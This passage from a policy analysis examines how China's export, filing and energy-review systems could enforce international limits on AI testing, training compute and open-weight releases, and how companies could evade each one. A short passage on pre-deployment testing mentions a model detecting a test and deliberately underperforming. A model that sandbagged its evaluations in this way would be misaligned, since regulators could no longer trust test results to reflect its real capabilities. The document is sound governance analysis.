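DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first companies publicly known to have registered. The state media outlet Yuyuan Tantian reported on 23 October, a week after the announcement, that both had completed the procedure "smoothly" and gone on to release models openly and license them for use abroad. Little more about the two registrations is public. Foreign observers were asking at the time whether China was closing itself off, so the outlet had a clear interest in showing that the procedure was quick.

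If the report is accurate, the duty already covers open-weight releases as well as private deals. That is reasonable, because an open-source licence gives people abroad permission to use the technology. But the form was plainly written for private deals. Applicants are asked for the recipient, destination and expected price, while an open release has no particular recipient or single destination, and usually no price.

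Whether a company sells its model or releases it for free also affects how MOFCOM could find it if it doesn't register. The ministry says exporters of restricted solar technology have to show a licence when they deal with banks, tax offices and customs. If officials applied the same rule to AI, a foreign customer's payment could expose an unlicensed sale. A free download doesn't pass through a bank or customs, but it is public, so officials could find an unregistered release by checking the sites where developers post their models.

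A private transfer of weights without payment would be the hardest to detect. An employee could copy the files to a server abroad in a few hours, and the registration system would not show it. Chemical exports go through customs checks, but MOFCOM has no equivalent for files and depends mostly on companies to report themselves.

Companies were still waiting for more detailed instructions in late October, according to Yuyuan Tantian. Since before the announcement, they have had to consider two parallel sets of rules, as the law firm Han Kun explained in *AI 企业出海（三）* (2026). A company could comply with one set and still break the other. The two sets are the technology catalogue and the Export Control Law, which covers goods and technology with both civilian and military uses.

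### A threshold for exports only

MOFCOM gives safety as one reason for the draft. Its spokesperson warned that attackers could use some of the listed technologies against critical infrastructure, and that security would suffer if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained them. The spokesperson also said the controls should help keep AI under human control. The draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and would restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities.

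The CAC's content test doesn't explicitly cover these dangers. But the export rules apply only when technology leaves China. A Chinese company could develop the same malicious-code tools and supply them to a customer in China without MOFCOM's approval under the catalogue, although other Chinese laws might forbid it.

Chinese media also give reasons that have little to do with safety. Analysts quoted in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-owned Global Times, said that China now sells technology as well as buying it from abroad, and needed to stop its core technologies from flowing out. Nanfengchuang describes the policy as putting technological sovereignty first. The tests support this view, because size and rank are better signs of commercial value than of danger.

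The draft is still the best evidence that Chinese ministries can base permit conditions on an AI model's technical properties. They chose numerical criteria, consulted the companies and set up a reporting system that at least two developers used within a week. They needed neither a treaty nor a new AI law to do this. If China agreed to limit transfers of powerful models to other countries, MOFCOM would already have most of the legal tools to enforce the limit.

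A cap on training would need different tools. Training determines whether a model meets the compute test, but under the draft this matters only when someone wants to export the model. Nobody has to tell MOFCOM before a large training run starts or after it finishes. A developer that kept its most powerful model on servers in China and sold access to it worldwide through an API would never have to register it with the ministry.

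## Three possible AI limits traced through Chinese licensing

MOFCOM wrote its draft thresholds for China's own purposes. An international limit would begin with a promise to other governments, and China's promises so far are vague. The three understandings on AI that it reached with the United States in the autumn of 2026 contain no number that a ministry could write into a permit.

### What China and the United States have agreed

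Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. During the Beijing summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced plans for a protocol to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful AI models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

In September the US and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Their announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. In both, the governments promise a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text replaces the Chinese text's "AI" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

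In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel also needs a domestic reporting rule, because Chinese officials can only pass on incidents they know about. The CAC's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require companies to report serious ones within a few hours. These rules would probably cover a model that broke into another company's network, but probably not one that deceived its testers in a laboratory.

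The Shenzhen summit added two more understandings. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The other understanding concerns military decisions, and its public wording comes from Bessent. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first describes it as covering "any military decisions" and then as forbidding AI to act alone in "major military actions", a narrower version that would let AI take minor actions alone. A week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The understanding applies to armed forces, which need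 neither a CAC filing nor a MOFCOM licence.

Trump has ruled out anything much stricter. He told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Before the September summit, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, in a statement carried by Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

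Chinese officials describe their position differently. In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). In September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that China wanted the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI, Xinhua reported. Neither statement commits China to a limit.

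No international agreement yet sets how much compute a Chinese developer may use, which tests its model must pass or which weights it must keep private, so the three limits below are hypothetical.

### Dangerous-capability tests before deployment

China could promise that no Chinese company would deploy a frontier model before testing whether it could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or escape human control. Of the three limits, this is the closest to what the US and Chinese governments already discuss. Bessent expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

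The CAC would be the obvious body to enforce the promise, with the standards committee TC260 writing the tests. The CAC could add the test results to the filing dossier, but filing doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad. An international agreement would probably count both as deployment. To cover these models, the agencies behind the Interim Measures would then have to amend the measures, or the State Council would have to issue a regulation.

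The permit would take effect after training and before launch. A model that was denied a permit would still exist on the developer's servers, where staff could use it and thieves could copy it. The developer could also train the model to refuse the dangerous questions and submit it again. This training might be enough for a chatbot behind a company's own filters, but it would be much less useful for an open-weight model, because users can remove the refusals.

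The simplest way to cheat would be to submit one version of a model and serve another. Officials question a model through test accounts and have no copy of it to compare. They could ask for a hash, a short code calculated from the model's parameter file. Changing even one parameter changes the hash, so an inspector could check whether the model on the company's servers was the one that passed. But developers update their models constantly, and each update would produce a new hash. The rule would have to define which updates need a new test, which the current standard doesn't do.

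A model that detects the test and passes it by deliberately doing badly is a harder problem. A hash cannot reveal this, because the model in use is the same one that passed.

Under this limit, the CAC's public list would show other governments only that a model had passed. But they could test the model themselves once it was public, much as foreign stations sampled the air for CFC-11. Britain's AI Security Institute has already tested Kimi K3.

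Suppose the CAC reported publicly that a model had solved 25 percent of 300 cyberattack tasks, and a foreign institute running the same tasks got 40 percent. The random error on the difference between two such scores is about 4 percentage points, so chance would rarely produce a gap of 15. The foreign testers might have given the model better tools or more time, which can raise a score substantially. But because the CAC had published its score, they would still have a specific discrepancy to raise with Chinese officials.

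Foreign testers would have the exact model file if its weights were open. If the model were closed, the company could recognise the testers' accounts and connect them to a safer version. Outsiders could not test a model that the company used only internally.

### Approval of large training runs

The second hypothetical promise is that no Chinese company would start a training run above 10^26 operations without approval.

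No Chinese body has that power today, because neither the CAC's filings nor MOFCOM's export draft covers training. The National Development and Reform Commission is the most likely to get it, because it plans a law on computing power and already oversees energy reviews of large building projects. Rules dating from 2016 require such a review for any project that will use more than 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. The industry ministry, MIIT, licenses companies that sell data-centre hosting. Officials therefore have paperwork on most large data centres, but neither the energy review nor the hosting licence depends on what the chips compute.

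A training permit could borrow the form of a chemical quota. The developer would declare its chips and how long it meant to run them, and the ministry would approve a ceiling:

operations used = number of chips × useful operations per second per chip × seconds

Inspectors could then compare the declaration with the data centre's records. Of the three limits, only this one takes effect before the model exists. It would also be the most intrusive for companies, which would have to tell officials about projects they hide from competitors.

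A developer could try to keep its reported training compute under the threshold by labeling part of a run as a separate experiment, or by claiming that the chips were answering customers' questions. It could also split the training with an affiliate, unless the rule required adding their compute together.

A developer could also train a model abroad. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on advanced chips in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Business Standard reported that the rule is meant to keep China from using this computing power offshore. A Chinese permit could bind a Chinese company wherever it trained, but Chinese inspectors would have no right to enter a data centre in Malaysia. The host government could inspect it, and the United States could ask about the chips.

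Other governments would have little direct evidence of a training run inside China. Outsiders can't measure training compute from a finished model's answers, so they would have to detect the computing itself.

### Would anyone notice a run of 10^26 operations?

An Nvidia H100 chip has a theoretical peak of about 10^15 operations per second in the number format commonly used for training. Large runs lose much of this while chips wait for data from memory or from one another, so 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second is a reasonable assumption. A run of 10^26 operations then takes:

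10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

Finishing the computation in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would take about 29,000 chips. Each chip might need about 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, which comes to about 40 megawatts for the whole site.

| Run | Chips | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^26 operations in 100 days | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 10^26 operations in 200 days | 14,500 | 20 MW |
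| 10^26 operations in a year | 7,900 | 11 MW |
| Same result a year later, with algorithms six times as efficient, in 100 days | 4,800 | 7 MW |

The estimate also applies to the H200, which has the same peak speed and is the best Nvidia chip China can buy under US licences. AsiaOne reported that Bessent told CNBC Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to build their own chips. If a Chinese chip had half the useful speed, the number needed would double to about 58,000.

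Electricity use would help Chinese officials most. A site drawing 40 megawatts uses about 350 million kilowatt-hours a year, seventy times the threshold for an energy review, and would normally buy them from a state-owned grid company. Officials would almost certainly notice the site, but many ordinary data centres draw as much power. The pattern of use might help them identify training, since a training run tends to use its chips day and night, while demand for a chatbot falls when people sleep. A company could obscure the pattern by running other work at the same site.

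Foreign governments can't read the meter, but they can photograph construction, cooling equipment and power lines, and detect heat with infrared images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared satellite pictures of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, with company announcements. The pictures and announcements did not always match, and the analysts warn against relying on permits and company statements alone. Both sites were already well known, though, and satellites are much less likely to find a data center inside an ordinary warehouse.

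*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, says that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalent chips would be difficult to hide, but that other governments still could not rule one out with full confidence. The run in the first row of the table needs less than a third of that many chips.

Chip records are the other main source. According to the same survey, 20.2 million AI chips have been produced, and researchers can trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. They could probably trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million chips as fast as an H100 could do about 35 of these runs at once. The missing chips are presumably scattered around the world, and many may be slower, so 35 is an upper limit on the number of runs someone could hide in China. But the records aren't complete enough to rule out one hidden run.

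US export controls make chip records less complete, because a Chinese company with smuggled Nvidia chips has a strong reason to leave them off any register that American officials might see. An agreement that required complete records might need some form of amnesty for chips already in China, which it would be hard to persuade US officials to accept.

Inspections could verify how a company uses its chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would have countries accept continuous checks of chip use at declared sites. Inspectors could measure power, heat and network traffic without reading the company's data, and sensitive sites could have more automatic equipment and fewer foreign visitors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses another method,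 in which the company records what its chips did and inspectors rerun a random sample of that work on trusted chips to see if the results match.

Both methods begin with a declared site. For undeclared sites, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining satellite images and suppliers' records with inspections of suspect buildings. It also recommends checking a data centre's design for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants. No Chinese AI rule gives foreign inspectors such access.

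A developer could also divide a run among many smaller sites. Ten sites of 2,900 chips would draw about 4 megawatts each and attract much less attention. This normally slows training, because chips in different cities have to exchange large amounts of data. China has been working on faster links. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a network that joins 40 cities and that its builders claim is 98 percent as efficient as a single data centre. Introl sells data-centre services, and the claim is not evidence that anyone has trained a frontier model this way. If the claim held for such training, the size of a building would not reliably indicate the size of a run.

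The last row of the table is probably the most worrying for a treaty. Each year of better algorithms shrinks the site inspectors have to find. This is one reason some researchers want to limit the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such limits, including some for finding covert projects.

Chinese officials could therefore probably find a 100-day run of this size if a law required them to look and gave them the power to demand the logs. Foreign governments might well find the building, but without inspections they would struggle to prove what happened inside.

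### The ban on cryptocurrency mining

China has already tried to stop companies from using computers for a forbidden purpose. Cryptocurrency miners earn new coins by using computers to solve numerical puzzles, which takes a lot of electricity. In May 2021 a State Council committee announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, citing financial risk. Provinces cut off miners' power over the next two months. In September the National Development and Reform Commission and other agencies banned new mining projects and ordered local governments to phase out existing ones.

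The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates miners' locations from the internet addresses they use to join large mining groups. By its figures, China's share of the world's Bitcoin computing was about 75 percent in September 2019 and 44 percent in May 2021. It was zero in July and August 2021, then 22 percent in September.

Miners could hardly have rebuilt a fifth of the world's capacity in a month. The Cambridge researchers thought it more likely that many had never stopped and had hidden behind foreign internet addresses until they felt safer, which would make the figure of zero a measurement error.

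The ban had a large effect. Bitcoin's total computing power fell by about half between May and early July, and many miners moved their machines to the United States or Kazakhstan. But some mining continued in China. In November 2025, Reuters reported an estimate by Hashrate Index, an industry data service, that China's share of Bitcoin mining had been about 14 percent that October.

Bitcoin mining worldwide used very roughly 10 gigawatts in the autumn of 2021, so 22 percent of it would have been about 2 gigawatts, or about fifty times the power of the training site estimated above. Miners would have used this much power in China even though the state owns the grid.

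Local officials were part of the reason for this. From 2017, Xiao Yi, the Communist Party secretary of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, supported a large mining company with subsidies and guaranteed electricity. The company's power use was metered, but by the official account, Xiao had staff falsify statistics and reclassify that use to hide what the company was doing. A court sentenced him to life in prison in August 2023 for bribery and abuse of power.

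Cryptocurrency mining is much easier to hide than training a frontier model. A miner can put a few hundred machines in a shed beside a small dam and use a slow internet connection, because the machines work separately. Training needs thousands of expensive chips with very fast links, and engineers who are well known in the industry. The mining ban is therefore weak evidence that a large lab could hide a training run at one site. It is better evidence of what might happen once frontier models can be trained across small sites, when inspectors would depend on hundreds of local governments for information.

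### No open-weight release above a capability level

Under the third promise, Chinese companies would keep the weights of their most dangerous models private. MOFCOM would be the main body responsible, because its registration requirement already seems to cover open releases.

But registration gives the ministry no grounds for refusal, and the draft catalogue would grant open releases an automatic licence. MOFCOM would have to move models above the agreed level into ordinary licensing, under which it could refuse. It may not need a new law to do this, because China's Foreign Trade Law has long allowed the government to restrict exports when a treaty China has joined requires it. A summit understanding with no published text would be a much weaker basis than a treaty.

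The ministry would also need tests, which TC260 could write together with those for the first limit, but the two permits would have different gaps. Export rules cover what leaves China, so a company might argue that it had posted its weights only for Chinese users, even though people abroad could download them from the same public website. A CAC rule against publishing such weights at all would be simpler.

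The permit would take effect just before the upload, the last point at which it can help. A company that publishes a dangerous model does most of the damage on the first day, whereas a chemical plant that makes illegal CFC-11 adds to the damage every month, so catching the plant late still helps.

If negotiators fixed the limit at the general capability of the best public models of early December 2026, Moonshot could reach it with an open model within a year. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro was then 93 days behind the frontier on public benchmarks, so at the same pace it could reach the limit in March 2027. Open models have trailed by eight to ten months on private tests, which would put the date in late summer or autumn. A limit based on specific dangers would be reached on different dates, since a model can be strong at mathematics and weak at biology.

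A company could avoid the limit by releasing a model just below it and leaving users abroad to train the model further or add tools that make it more capable. It could also publish a harmless base model and, some weeks later, a small add-on file that increases the model's abilities. Officials would need to set the limit low enough to leave a margin for such improvements, and assess related files together. A leak would be harder to deal with, because an employee could post the weights anonymously and the company could call it theft.

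Of the three limits, this one would be the easiest for other governments to check. They can download the model, compare its parameters with those of known models to find out where it came from, and run their own tests. Scientists took about six years to discover and report the rise in CFC-11 emissions, whereas a new open model gets tested within days. But detecting a violation would only let governments punish the company or deter others, because a released file can't be recalled.

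### Could the ministries do it, and would Beijing let them?

People who think China could enforce such limits usually point first to the small number of companies involved. Six developers matter most for now. In 2019 the environment ministry found 320 people to take shifts at 16 chemical plants, and the same number would provide more than fifty inspectors for each developer. AI inspectors would need different skills, though, and people who can read a training log can earn far more at the companies they would be inspecting.

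The state's leverage over these companies also goes well beyond the small fines in its AI rules. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days before it was due. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about US$2.8 billion, for abusing its market position. In 2026 ministries blocked Meta's purchase of Manus even though the start-up had moved to Singapore.

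Matt Sheehan argues that officials turned the generative-AI filing into something close to a licence, which supports this view. They could do the same with a weapons test. But the precedent is limited, because officials changed the filing to control content, which the Party already cared about a great deal.

Madeline Carr, who studies global politics and cybersecurity at University College London, described the opposite situation in a 2016 article on Britain and the United States, where both governments relied on private companies to protect important networks. Politicians were reluctant to claim the authority to impose strict rules, and companies did not want to be responsible for national security. The comparison helps explain why many observers expect Chinese ministries to find it easier to impose such rules, though Carr was not writing about China or AI. Chinese officials rarely hesitate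 to claim authority, but they do depend on companies for expertise, as MOFCOM did when it set the technical limits in its export draft.

In her book *High Wire* (2024), Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar at the University of Southern California, describes Chinese regulation of technology companies as a cycle. Officials are lax for years, crack down hard once top leaders signal displeasure, and relax again when the economy suffers. The Alibaba fine came during one of these crackdowns. The cycle gives reason to doubt that licensing would enforce a compute limit, which would need the same strictness every year, including years when growth was poor and a Chinese lab was close to overtaking an American one.

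Zhang also argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that China's AI rules give the public little protection and mainly signal support for the industry. She thinks this leniency could lead to accidents. Her article predates the 2026 export draft and the latest safety framework, but no developer has yet had to hold back a model because of either document.

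Concordia AI is more hopeful about China's intentions. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, argued in *Time* magazine in August 2025 that China was taking AI safety seriously. His examples included a campaign in which the authorities removed more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules. The campaign is good evidence that Chinese officials can act against many products at once, but most of the offences concerned missing filings, harmful content and labels rather than frontier risks.

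Rivalry with the United States may weaken China's will to enforce AI limits more than any domestic obstacle. Bessent claimed in May that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead, according to Lawder. He had an obvious motive for saying so, but if he was right, China's interest should fade as its models catch up. In November he called for American labs to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official who heard this would have trouble persuading colleagues to hold Chinese companies back while the United States refused any limit. China got payments and protected its export trade by joining the CFC treaty, but the 2026 understandings offer nothing similar.

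The usual reply is that the two countries share some dangers regardless of which is ahead. A criminal group with an open-weight model could attack Chinese hospitals as easily as American ones. This argument is strongest for the first and third limits, which would mainly keep dangerous models from reaching the public. It is weaker for a training limit, because each government might suspect the other of continuing to train in secret.

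Local protection is easier to manage. Cities that pay millions of yuan for each filed model have little reason to report a favoured developer, and the Fuzhou mining case shows how far an official may go to protect a local business. But the main developers are in a few large cities, so a central ministry could inspect them directly, which would not work for hundreds of small data centres.

Secrecy affects other governments more than Chinese regulators. The ministries may know exactly what a developer has done and still publish only a name and a date. In the HFC-23 case, China reported its emissions each year, but atmospheric measurements implied emissions several times as high. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to develop a "habit of talking" before an emergency. Regular contact could help resolve innocent discrepancies, but without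 data to compare, officials on one side would have only the other side's word.

Military and state-run projects are outside the licensing system. The CAC's filings don't cover military research, and Article 31 of the 2023 law on foreign relations would let officials put national security before a treaty. The United States presents the same problem, since its government would be unlikely to open a secret military project to Chinese inspectors. An agreement could apply only to commercial developers, but each side would then worry that the other had moved its largest training runs into a military laboratory.

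Such a project would still need tens of thousands of chips, as well as experienced engineers, most of whom work for companies that already have to file with the CAC. If a well-known team left Alibaba or DeepSeek and stopped publishing, foreign analysts would probably notice, but they would have much more trouble finding out what the team was training.
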